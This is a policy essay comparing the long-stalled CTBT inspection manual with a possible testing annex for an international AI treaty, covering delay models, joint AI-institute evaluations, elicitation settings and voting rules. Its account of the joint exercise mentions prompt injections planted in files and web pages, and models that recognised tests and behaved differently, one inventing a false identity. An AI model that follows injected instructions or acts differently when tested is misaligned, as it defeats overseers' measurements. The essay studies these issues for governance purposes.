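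Suppose a clause in the manual is worth 1 unit a year to a government, starting next year. The government discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 a year, so a unit next year is worth 0.95 today, a unit the year after is worth 0.95², and so on. The clause's total value today is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 units. If waiting a year gives the government a 5 percent chance of winning the clause, that chance is worth 0.95 units. The government gains by waiting if a year's delay does it less than 0.95 units of harm.

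States have less reason to hold out over a text they will soon replace. With a discount factor of 0.5, the clause is worth only 1 and the same chance is worth only 0.05, so even a small loss from delay is a reason to settle.

| | Discount factor | Value of the clause | Value of a 5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting text, in use from next year | 0.95 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Text soon replaced | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
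| Lasting text, in use 20 years later | 0.95 | 6.8 | 0.34 |

The last row is closer to the manual's real situation, because nobody can use the manual until the treaty enters into force. If that happens 20 years later than in the first row, the chance of winning the clause is worth about a third as much. But delay also does less harm. When nobody could have used the manual anyway, a government that waits a year loses little more than its delegates' time, so waiting can still be worthwhile.

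Fearon's own model is a war of attrition. Two states choose between two agreements, each prefers a different one, and both pay a price every year until one gives in. He scales the yearly benefit of cooperation to 1. Let *D* be the yearly difference between the two agreements, *c₁* and *c₂* the yearly costs to each side of having no agreement, and *r* the rate at which both discount the future. If neither side gives in at once, the expected delay is

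*D* ÷ [*r* × (1 + *c₁* + *c₂* − *D*)].

In one of his examples, *D* is 1, both costs are 5, *r* is 0.1, and the expected delay is one year. If both costs fall to 0.5 and *r* to 0.05, the expected delay rises to 20 years. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay, and the lower costs multiply it by ten. The model also has solutions with shorter delays, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that the length of the delay depends heavily on whether delay hurts.

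The argument fits several facts about the manual. Its first version will be hard to change, because a substantive change needs 34 of the Executive Council's 51 votes. A state that wins a clause now would need only 17 allies on the Council to keep it. States had less reason to fight over any one version of the monitoring manuals, because the group revised them repeatedly in their early years.

Fearon also found that deadlines trade negotiators set for themselves did little to elicit final offers. In the Kennedy Round in the 1960s, the key concessions came only when the US negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. Coxhead's eight-session target was also self-imposed, and Britain assured Iran that it wasn't a deadline.

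But durability can't be enough to cause a long delay. The treaty's own inspection rules, in Part II of the Protocol, are even harder to change than the manual, yet negotiators finished them in less than three years. In 1996 many governments wanted a treaty soon, and when consensus failed they took the text to a vote.

The model leaves out a good deal. It has two states, whereas Working Group B has nearly 190, and their delegates could trade hundreds of clauses against each other. It also allows only two agreements, although real negotiators can look for a third. In 1963, after six years of talks on a comprehensive test ban that stuck mainly on how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them, the United States and the Soviet Union settled for a partial ban that needed no inspections. Fearon also lists other causes of delay, including complexity, scientific disagreement and the time governments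 need to build support at home.

Most importantly, the model assumes that both sides prefer either possible agreement to none. A state that prefers no manual would behave much like one holding out for a better manual. Fearon also expects states not to bargain seriously over an agreement they think will never hold. In 2009, delegates fought over single words, which looks like hard bargaining. Policy statements in 2026 that do not mention the manual look more like indifference. Conflict may have created the brackets, and low expectations may have since kept them in place.

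The best explanation on this evidence is that states had a real conflict over inspections and lost almost nothing by leaving it unresolved. Because the manual needs consensus, states that disagree can delay it. The American absence, the new techniques and the wait for exercises explain part of the delay, but none of them explains why there was no end in sight after 2014.

### Does the delay do any harm?

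The delay may not matter. Nobody can request an inspection, and both exercises and inspector training use drafts of the manual. In Vienna, for example, 13 trainees from ten states took a four-day course on writing inspection reports, based on the treaty and the manual's guidelines (CTBTO). Even with a finished manual, inspectors could not go to Lop Nur, because the treaty is not in force (Arms Control Association).

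A finished manual would not end the bargaining either. In *Banning the Bang or the Bomb?*, Melamud, Meerts and Zartman treat building an international regime as a negotiation that resumes repeatedly after the first agreement. *CTBT On-Site Inspection: A Special Case of Post-Agreement Negotiation* applies this idea to inspections and predicts that states will keep negotiating in the Executive Council while inspectors negotiate technical details with the inspected state. Chalmers and Wingo also cite a concession by the US National Academy of Sciences that the Council might demand so much evidence that it never calls an inspection.

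The objection is largely right so far. The delay has used up money and expert time and left the Secretariat to train people on text that may change, but it has not prevented any inspections.

Nine states must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. If they all did so at the start of 2027, the first Conference would open about seven months later. Working Group B met in March and August in 2026, so it would probably have one regular session before the Conference to settle what it has argued about since the 1990s.

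The Conference also elects the Executive Council, so no inspection could start before the Conference met. If the Conference then failed to approve the equipment list, an inspected state could turn the instruments away at the border. Without an approved manual, that state could dispute almost any procedure the inspectors tried to follow.

FAS notes that the treaty does not quantify its verification requirements, so it is little help in judging whether the system would be ready. States that wanted to go ahead with a partial manual could say it was good enough, and an accused state could disagree.

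The Secretariat could fill the gaps with its own procedures but, unlike the chemical weapons inspectors, it would have no routine inspections in which to test them. An accused government could negotiate over any gap in the manual while the evidence decayed.

This scenario is unlikely, not least because President Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear testing. But some of the nine may look at the verification system before they decide. According to Bjertén, Israel told the 2025 conference that a robust system in the Middle East was one of its main considerations. Israel was complaining about monitoring stations in the region, not the manual, so finishing the manual would remove at most a small obstacle.

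If the group ran out of time, the Conference could still approve a manual by a vote. Somebody would then have to choose between the competing versions of each bracketed paragraph. Every outvoted state would still be bound by the treaty, and might one day have to admit inspectors under rules it had opposed.

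## What an AI testing annex would leave to technical bodies

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement contains an annex on how to test AI models. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. According to GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, these states must ensure that people develop and use AI in ways that respect human rights and democratic values. But the convention doesn't prescribe specific tests for models.

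The two American–Chinese summits of autumn 2026 did not fill this gap, because neither produced a public commitment on testing. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails". They discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). They also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how.

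The nearest things to an AI testing annex are the joint tests that government AI institutes have run and the full treaties that researchers have drafted. The institutes had to settle practical details without a treaty, and the draft treaties leave most of the details of testing open.

### Three rounds of joint testing

The institutes belong to a network founded in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not among its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

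The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a trial run on a single model in November 2024 (Singapore AISI, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

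The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the others used test code its institute had published.

Singapore led one half of the exercise, which tested two anonymous models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or could lead a careless agent to leak a password. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk.

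Besides the list of tasks, the institutes had to standardise the translation and the definition of success. Before translating about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, they had to decide which parts of a computer program to translate. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and the score would then partly measure the translation. An agent failed if it carried out even part of a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Some tasks were hard to classify. For example, the institutes debated whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

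The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. Each figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks. A score near the larger model's average of 46 percent therefore has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the gaps between languages may be due to chance.

The results also depended on who marked the answers. Human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other, and two further models used as automatic judges disagreed with the humans more often. The better judge differed from them on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, again depending on the language. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, but a judge model might pass it. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter.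 A working group for a treaty between the United States and China could spend several sessions on that finding alone.

In July 2026, 20 months after the first exercise, the network published some of its experience in NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers the automated evaluation of language models. Delegates in Vienna took much longer to complete their first reading of the inspection manual.

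But the institutes had little reason to disagree. The document is not binding, the organisers of the third exercise said the models' results were not their main interest, and no government was accused of anything. Even so, NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, called the agreement reached by February a "preliminary consensus" and said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

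### What changes a score

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out what an AI model can do, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. A treaty that limits capabilities has to address it, because a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough.

The other half of the third exercise, led by the British institute, measured some of these effects. Evaluators from Britain, Australia and the European Union gave 119 hacking puzzles to two openly available models, called E and F. Forty of the puzzles came from Cybench, which was written for professionals, and 79 came from Intercode, which turned out to be much easier. Each model had 10 attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The evaluators then changed one setting at a time.

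| Change | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions on how to reason | Not significant |
| One programming tool removed | Not significant |
| 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Almost none for Model E |
| Higher temperature (more random choice of words) | Lower for Model E, no clear change for Model F |

Seah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the settings they tested made so little difference. The choice of puzzles mattered more than any of them. The result is reassuring, but it does not show that elicitation is unimportant, because the extra instructions were mild, the two programming tools could largely replace each other, and nobody tried further training.

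An annex that fixed only the temperature would leave a tester or company some freedom to influence the score through another setting, which limits the words a model can choose from at each step. Model E had no such limit, while Model F was restricted to the 64 most likely words. The evaluators suspect that this is why temperature hardly affected F.

Larger token budgets helped up to a point. When the evaluators recalculated the results for smaller budgets, Model F solved more than half of the Intercode puzzles with 125,000 tokens, and both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million. On Cybench, the success rate was barely 5 percent at 150,000 tokens, so testers who stopped there would have missed some of what the models could do. But doubling Model E's budget hardly helped it, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts.

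The number of attempts affects some measures more than others. Going beyond five attempts did little to make the average success rate more certain. But Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts and not in others, and Model F did the same on 45. If a treaty requires testing whether a model can solve a puzzle at all, the result for about half of these puzzles could depend on the number of attempts.

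### A limit of 50 percent

Suppose a treaty forbids any model that has more than a 50 percent chance of completing a certain dangerous task, and leaves the number of attempts to an annex. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* attempts is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Success rate per attempt that reaches the limit |
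|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 6.7% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 2.02% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 1.96% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.69% |

The same model is legal at 34 attempts and illegal at 35. The last column shows how often a model can succeed per attempt and still be legal. With 10 attempts, the treaty allows any model that succeeds less than about once in 15 tries, and with 100, less than about once in 145. The 50 percent limit in the main text is the same in both cases, so a technical body could make the treaty nearly ten times as strict without changing the main text.

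The right number of attempts depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can let a model try a thousand times and will know at once when it has broken in. But someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may have time and materials for only a few attempts, and may not know which step went wrong. A single number for every kind of test would therefore be too strict for some tasks or too lenient for others.

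Testers also have to measure the success rate, which takes more attempts than the clause mentions. A tester who makes only 10 attempts will see no successes 82 percent of the time. Even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of almost 3 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. At that rate, the model would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding within 35 attempts, well over the limit. A company could reasonably cite 100 failures as evidence that its model is within the limit, and a rival government could just as reasonably reply that they prove nothing.

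The example assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often untrue in real tests. Two models could both average a 2 percent success rate across 100 different tasks. With 100 attempts per task, a model that has a 2 percent chance on each task will solve about 87 of them, while a model that always solves two tasks and can never solve the other 98 will still have solved only two. If an annex recorded only averages, its readers could not tell these models apart.

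With a fixed token budget, more attempts also means shorter ones. A budget of 25 million tokens allows 10 attempts of 2.5 million or 100 of 250,000. Many short attempts might suit the Intercode puzzles but could understate a model's ability on Cybench. So the annex would have to set both numbers or specify who chooses them.

### What the draft treaties delegate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has published the fullest draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement's main limits are on the computation used to train a model, counted in basic arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further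 training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation, which is much easier to define. They still need capability tests to find out whether those limits are in the right place. A short article in the draft allows an international technical body to require evaluations of declared models. Under the draft, "the methods used for reviews will be determined by" that body, which may also update them.

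The text therefore omits everything covered in the previous two sections, from the number of attempts to the choice of judge. The drafters know that these details matter. In their commentary, they warn that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on an important test, and they say that annexes would have to supply many of the details.

The technical body can order a pause in training if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but the draft does not define "worrisome". A government whose leading company had received such an order would want to know how many attempts the testers had made.

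A second text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the same subject, and shares much of the first text's wording. Its article on testing is almost identical, but its voting rules are very different.

| | Agreement led by two countries | Treaty with a larger council |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
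| Urgent change to a computation limit | The head of the technical body can make it alone, for 30 days | Same |
| Keeping that change | Both countries must agree | Majority vote, after 24 hours of seeking consensus |
| Training runs that need approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | Approved if the agency doesn't reply in 30 days, though it can extend this |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Both countries must agree | Majority vote |

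In the two-country version, each council member can also veto any decision of the technical body. Either government could therefore reject a test method because its own models do badly on it. The veto extends to inspections, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, which an accused state cannot do alone under the CTBT.

Decisions in the larger council are hard to block but might pass too easily. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change a limit. The two most important countries in AI could be bound by a limit they had both voted against. They would probably refuse to join on those terms, which may be why Scher and colleagues gave them vetoes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the arrangement with two countries, in which the technical body updates thresholds and standards and the council retains the authority to modify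 the agreement.

Both drafts give the technical body more freedom than Working Group B has, because a professional staff writes the methods and governments have to act to stop it. But no government has negotiated these texts. The CTBT's division between treaty and manual also looked reasonable in 1996, and the manual is still unfinished.

### The manual's disputes in AI form

A dispute over the number of attempts and the amount of computing power would closely resemble the one in Vienna over the spacing of seismic stations. More attempts detect rarer successes at a higher cost, just as more stations detect weaker aftershocks. The parties can't sensibly choose either number until they agree on how rare a success or how weak an aftershock they want to detect. They would also disagree again about whether to set firm rules or rely on experts' judgement. Evaluators would want to follow up a promising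 result with more attempts, and the developer would complain that they had kept going until they found something.

An AI testing annex could also face a demand like Russia's for the source code of inspection software, since a government would want to know what the test program does to a model and whether it keeps a copy of the answers. This is easier to meet for AI because the American code used in the third exercise is public. But the tasks are harder to share than the program. A company that sees them in advance can train its model to pass, or to fail where failing suits the company. Testers therefore have a good reason for secrecy that inspectors with a camera don't. And if a commercial model marks the answers, reading the test program won't show how that model arrives at its marks.

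Managed access would become a dispute over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and its reasoning, the text it produces on the way to an answer. Testers can do a good deal by sending questions and reading the answers, but they need deeper access to try further training. According to Seah and colleagues, the reasoning can also reveal unsafe behaviour that ends harmlessly. But the weights are the company's product, and a competitor might learn from the reasoning how to build a similar model.

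The two-country draft is unclear on this point. It requires protection of sensitive information and bars governments from access to models they did not train. But another article has the technical body pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered, and a company must show that body all its training code before a monitored run. Under a literal reading, an American firm's code could end up in Beijing and a Chinese firm's in Washington. The delegates in Vienna spent years on smaller ambiguities than this. The larger-council draft avoids the problem in its article on training, under which the agency keeps such information to itself unless it finds a violation.

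The tests in both drafts apply only to declared training, so an undeclared model would be discovered through intelligence or an informant, as a secret explosion might be through satellites. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not what a model inside it can do. Scher and colleagues also count cyber operations as national technical means. The most convincing evidence would be a copy of the model or its test results, and the accused government could call these stolen, forged or both. Iran wanted a veto over such evidence in 2009. The two-country draft in effect gives Washington and Beijing one, since neither has to accept an inspection, however good the evidence.

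### Where the likeness fails

The biggest difference is that people can repeat an AI test cheaply, unlike a full rehearsal of a nuclear inspection. In the third AI exercise, South Korea's institute alone tested a model at 11 temperature settings, five times each. If two governments disagree about whether 5 or 10 attempts give a steadier average, they can find out in days. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, a suspicious government can run the test at home without permission, which it can't do with another state's nuclear test site.

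This should make factual disputes much easier to settle than they were in Vienna. It helps less with the choice between 34 and 35 attempts in the example, because governments could agree on every measurement and still want different limits if they disagree about how much risk to accept.

AI testing methods also age much faster than nuclear inspection methods. An explosion in granite produces the same kind of aftershocks as it did in 1996, although the equipment list needed updating. The AI network began with a single model in November 2024. By its third exercise it was testing agents with tools, and many of its earlier methods no longer worked well enough. Computation limits age too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a company could use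 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring starts, to match a model that once took 10²⁴. Their draft would slow this by restricting research, but if some research got around the restriction, a limit that took states as long to revise as the manual has taken to write would be useless.

That makes delay more harmful than it has been in the nuclear case. An outdated test gives the governments it hurts a reason to compromise, but it also gives governments whose companies benefit from it a reason to wait.

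Another difference is that private companies hold most of the strongest AI systems, while a nuclear test site belongs to a state, which can let inspectors in if it wants to. A government that signs a testing annex has to make those companies comply, and they will lobby it over the details. They can also change a model after the test. The new version may be better at the forbidden task, so the annex would need a rule for when a change is large enough to require another test.

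Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In the English part of the third exercise, evaluators noticed at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller one, out of 156 tasks each. One agent invented personal data for a false identity and filled in an official application, while warning that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Unrealistic tools caused some of these cases, and testers can improve those tools. But the count includes only cases where the agent's text showed that it had recognised the test.

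We can't tell from this whether the scores were too high or too low. An agent that treats the task as a game may do things it would refuse to do for a real user, so the test would exaggerate the danger. Another might perform worse when it detects a test, and so stay under a limit it would otherwise exceed. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for a government that hides evidence, but the rock doesn't change because they are inspecting it. AI testers may have to allow for both an owner that hides evidence and a model that behaves differently when tested.

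## Ways to keep an AI testing annex working while its details are disputed

AI models and the methods for testing them change so fast that the parties to an AI agreement will probably still be arguing about its testing annex when they need to use it. The drafters can't prevent that, but they can decide which tests evaluators run in the meantime.

### Political questions in the main text

In Vienna, delegates used the manual to reopen questions about evidence and states' rights. An AI agreement should answer such questions before it hands anything to a technical body. Its main text could say:

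> Evaluators may test any model that a party has declared. They may test an undeclared model if two thirds of the parties agree that there is credible evidence it exists. They may question a model, read its reasoning and train it further on the developer's premises, but may not copy its weights.

Companies would object to the further training, and a government with a secret model would object to the second sentence. The 1990 protocol on the 150-kiloton limit shows that negotiators can settle this much detail in binding text, but both governments wanted that agreement. When governments don't want one, insisting on settling the details first may prevent any treaty.

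The alternative is a framework convention, which Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine as a model for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Such a treaty regulates in two steps, so states can join before they agree on the hard parts. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began this way. It committed its members to research but set no binding limits on emissions, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that approach. He proposes that the limits apply from the start and that the parties postpone agreeing only on the conditions for relaxing them.

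NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes an annex containing a common framework for testing frontier models, shared risk categories, and the thresholds at which developers must disclose information. Experts can work out much of the testing framework, but what counts as a risk and what a company must disclose are political choices. If the annex became part of a treaty, the risk categories and disclosure thresholds would be better in the main text.

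### A default protocol and a fixed start

The next clause would keep evaluators working when the parties disagree:

> Evaluators shall use the protocol in Annex A from the day this agreement enters into force until the parties replace it.

The CTBT's monitoring network runs on draft manuals in much the same way. For AI, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a similar idea for chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. Every member of a small group of major states or blocs would have to sign each new set of rules, which would expire after, say, three months so that nobody could keep using an old one. But if the group failed to agree on new rules, every chip would lock down, and one member could use that threat to demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the current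 rules. They also suggest a stricter baseline that the chips could return to.

Finke's proposal has a weaker fallback. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that wanted to end the limits could therefore refuse both the conditions and the extension. Finke also offers a variation in which a chosen subset of the parties could approve the conditions, which would make it harder for one government to block them.

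A default is of little use if the agreement has to wait for the annex. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but the World Health Assembly (2025) resolved to open it for signature only after they adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines. According to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), the assembly was to consider the annex in 2026, and the agreement would then need 60 ratifications. The negotiators missed that date, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

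In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing what "pathogens with pandemic potential" means. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations said they had agreed there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. No country can sign the agreement until the annex is finished. This link is understandable, because a country that shares pathogens will want the promised access to vaccines in writing before it signs.

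The drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this by making entry into force depend only on ratifications. Under the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), two ratifications are enough, and the treaty takes effect 60 days after the second. Any two states will do, so it could start with two that have no advanced AI. A more useful clause might read:

> This agreement enters into force 90 days after the United States, China and any five other states have ratified it, whether or not the parties have replaced Annex A.

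This lets two governments block the start, compared with 44 under the CTBT. Legislators may object that they are ratifying tests that could change, but with a default protocol in the text, they at least know how testing will begin.

### Voting when consensus fails

A two-thirds vote would stop one or two states from holding up a change indefinitely. The CTBT's Preparatory Commission has such a rule and has left the manual to consensus anyway, so a testing annex should make the vote automatic:

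> If a proposal to change the protocol has been open for six months without consensus, the chair shall put it to a vote. The parties adopt it if two thirds of those present and voting are in favour.

No government would then take the blame for calling the vote. But governments can still avoid a decision, as they have at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. On 4 December 2026 its members again put off adopting rules on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries supported the core design and a handful blocked progress.

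The agency's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He said that forcing a decision that divided the members could complicate the later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a serious argument for AI too, because evaluators depend on the outvoted state to let them in. However, preserving unity has meant a long delay. The members have not yet adopted the new rules, which would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned.

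Pressure from a powerful state can also decide the vote. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that in 2025 the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee on shipping emissions. Governments then approved a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year. Similar pressure could decide an automatic vote on a testing annex.

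The strongest states may also refuse to join if others can outvote them. Aarne and Petrie explain that this fear is reasonable because a majority could write a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to make that country share its technology. In a testing annex, the majority could choose tasks on which one country's models do badly. States that don't know whether they will be in the minority might accept the risk, but the United States and China know that they have the most to lose. They could also join and later leave, and Finke suggests allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the agreements he uses for comparison.

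An agreement without the United States or China would leave many of the strongest models untested, so the drafters may have to give both a veto, but it should cover only changes to the protocol. Either government could then block a new test it considered unfair while evaluators kept using the existing ones. Under Aarne and Petrie's system, the current rules lapse unless a majority extends them, so in a group of three, two members could refuse to extend them unless the third met their demands. A testing annex that stays in force until the parties replace it avoids this problem.

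Drafters also have to say which changes need the higher majority. Under *Article XIV* of the draft AI treaty with a 15-member council, the secretariat can change definitions and methods if a simple majority of the council agrees, but every party must accept changes to the purpose of an article or to the voting procedures. Raising the number of attempts from 10 to 100 is a change of method, yet it can make a limit nearly ten times as strict. Under the CTBT text published by CTBTO, a question counts as one of substance unless the larger majority decides otherwise. The same rule in an AI treaty would stop a narrow majority from tightening a limit by calling the change technical.

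### What the secretariat decides alone

States can't vote on every prompt and software update. The Secretariat in Vienna already writes its own CTBTO work instructions to support the draft manual, and an AI annex could make a similar division explicit:

> The parties set the access, the budget for each task and the success rate that tests must be able to detect. The secretariat chooses the tasks, prompts, software and marking method.

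This would let evaluators replace a leaked task the same day. The objection is that the secretariat could gain power that no state meant to give it. In the third joint testing exercise, the scores depended partly on who or what marked the answers. The secretariat's staff could therefore turn a pass into a fail by changing the judge, even if the binding rules stayed the same.

Finke sees a related difficulty with councils of experts, which might be more or less cautious than governments and might weigh unemployment against catastrophic risks differently. Governments that expect this would see a council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. He therefore wants the parties to accept the new organisation's conditions before they apply.

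A sensible limit on the secretariat's power to change tests would be based on how much each change affects scores. The secretariat could try every change on a fixed set of open-weight models, and the parties would have to approve any change that moved the average score by more than three points. The comparison must be with the version the parties last approved, because otherwise five changes of two points each could move the score by ten points without a vote. A change might still have no effect on these older models' scores but a large effect on a new model's, so governments should be able to repeat the comparison on their own models.

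### One version for everyone

The Secretariat in Vienna froze its draft of the manual for the exercise in Namibia. AI evaluators need the same stability within a round of tests, and all parties need to be under the same rules:

> Evaluators shall use the version in force on the first day of a round for every model tested in that round. A change applies to all parties from the same day. No party may make a reservation to the protocol.

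Companies would watch the schedule, and a developer could rush its model into the current round if the next version looked harder. A year-long round would make this worthwhile and would also leave evaluators with old tests, so three months may be better. Aarne and Petrie make a similar suggestion for their chips. The rules might last only a month at first, longer once they have proved stable, and less again if AI develops faster. If evaluators discover a serious mistake during a round, they should correct it and retest every model already tested in that round.

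The CTBT is a precedent for holding every party to the same version. It forbids reservations to its articles, and technical changes to parts of its Protocol take effect for every party on the same day, normally 180 days after the parties are notified that the changes have been approved. Half a year is too long for AI tests, but 30 days would give companies some time to prepare.

A state that lost the vote would probably want to keep using the old version, as Iran's 2009 proposal would have allowed for the manual, and it might do so secretly. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could approve new rules for everyone while extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. It could also delay its update until the others had installed theirs, leaving it the only one able to break the new rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest numbering the signed versions in sequence so that two can't be valid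 at once. For a testing annex, printing the version number and settings on every result may be enough, though this can't reveal an undeclared model.

### Trials before drafting

The CTBT's Preparatory Commission took over a worldwide seismic trial that scientists had already begun, while the inspectors had no full rehearsal until 2008. An AI agreement should try a method before anyone writes it into the protocol:

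> Before the parties vote on a new test, evaluators from at least three of them shall try it on the same models and publish the results within 90 days. The vote takes place even if the trial is incomplete.

Without the last sentence, a state that disliked a test could keep asking for more trials. China in particular should have a chance to take part, since it is outside the network that ran the joint exercises. Open-weight models would be the easiest to use because no company would have to reveal anything. But friendly evaluators testing a public model will not learn how a developer might cheat, so some participants should try to help the model pass dishonestly.

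### One dispute under two annexes

Suppose 15 states have an agreement on testing, and six companies release one model each in its first year. The states disagree about how much computation evaluators may use, measured in tokens per task. Each attempt at a task takes 2.5 million tokens. Nine states want 100 million tokens per task, enough for 40 attempts. Four states with leading AI companies want 5 million, enough for two. The other two states are undecided.

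The first annex requires consensus on the budget and has no default. The states meet after six months and again after twelve, and fail to agree both times. By then the evaluators have written software, translated tasks and practised on open-weight models, but they have not carried out any binding tests of the six new models. Three companies volunteer for tests, but each chooses its own budget, so nobody can compare the results.

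The second annex sets a default budget of 25 million tokens, or 10 attempts, and ten of the 15 states can vote to change it. The evaluators test the first model in the first month. After six months, nine states vote for a larger budget, one too few, so testing continues under the default. Meanwhile, the evaluators make 40 attempts per task on an open-weight model and find successes that did not appear in the first 10. The two undecided states repeat the experiment at home and decide to support the larger budget, which passes at the second meeting by 11 votes to four. After a year, the evaluators have comparable results for all six models and can test the next ones with four times the budget.

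Evaluators under the first annex could have run the same experiment and persuaded the same two governments, but the other four could still have blocked any decision. Those four would have done better than they asked, because they wanted small tests and would have faced no binding ones. Under the second annex, delay leaves the budget at five times what they want, so they have a reason to negotiate.

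The table shows how likely each budget is to produce at least one success on a dangerous task, if attempts are independent.

| Model's success rate per attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts (default) | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 51% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

The default would probably expose a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten. Under the first annex, the same model would get no binding test. But if a model succeeds in only one attempt out of fifty, the default would miss it more than four times out of five, and the larger budget would miss it almost half the time.

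### Weak defaults and bad tests

The second annex worked because its default budget was in the middle and only four states opposed a larger one. If the default had been 5 million tokens and six states had liked it, those six could have kept it indefinitely, because the other nine would have been one vote short of the ten needed to change it. States that want weak tests know this and will fight hardest over the default before they sign. Negotiators in a hurry to finish may give in because the default looks temporary.

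One remedy is to let the default become stricter by itself:

> The budget for each task doubles every year unless two thirds of the parties decide otherwise.

A budget of 5 million tokens would then exceed 100 million in the sixth year. Evaluators might waste money on computation that reveals little, as happened when they doubled one model's budget in the third joint exercise. The parties could stop the increase if enough of them agreed it was pointless.

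Another remedy is to begin with strict rules that can only be loosened. Aarne and Petrie think this might suit a world in which a major incident has convinced governments that advanced AI is dangerous but left them unsure how dangerous. Governments whose countries have leading AI companies would then have to bargain for every exception. However, the parties could not add a restriction when a new danger appeared, and a strict default would make those governments less likely to join.

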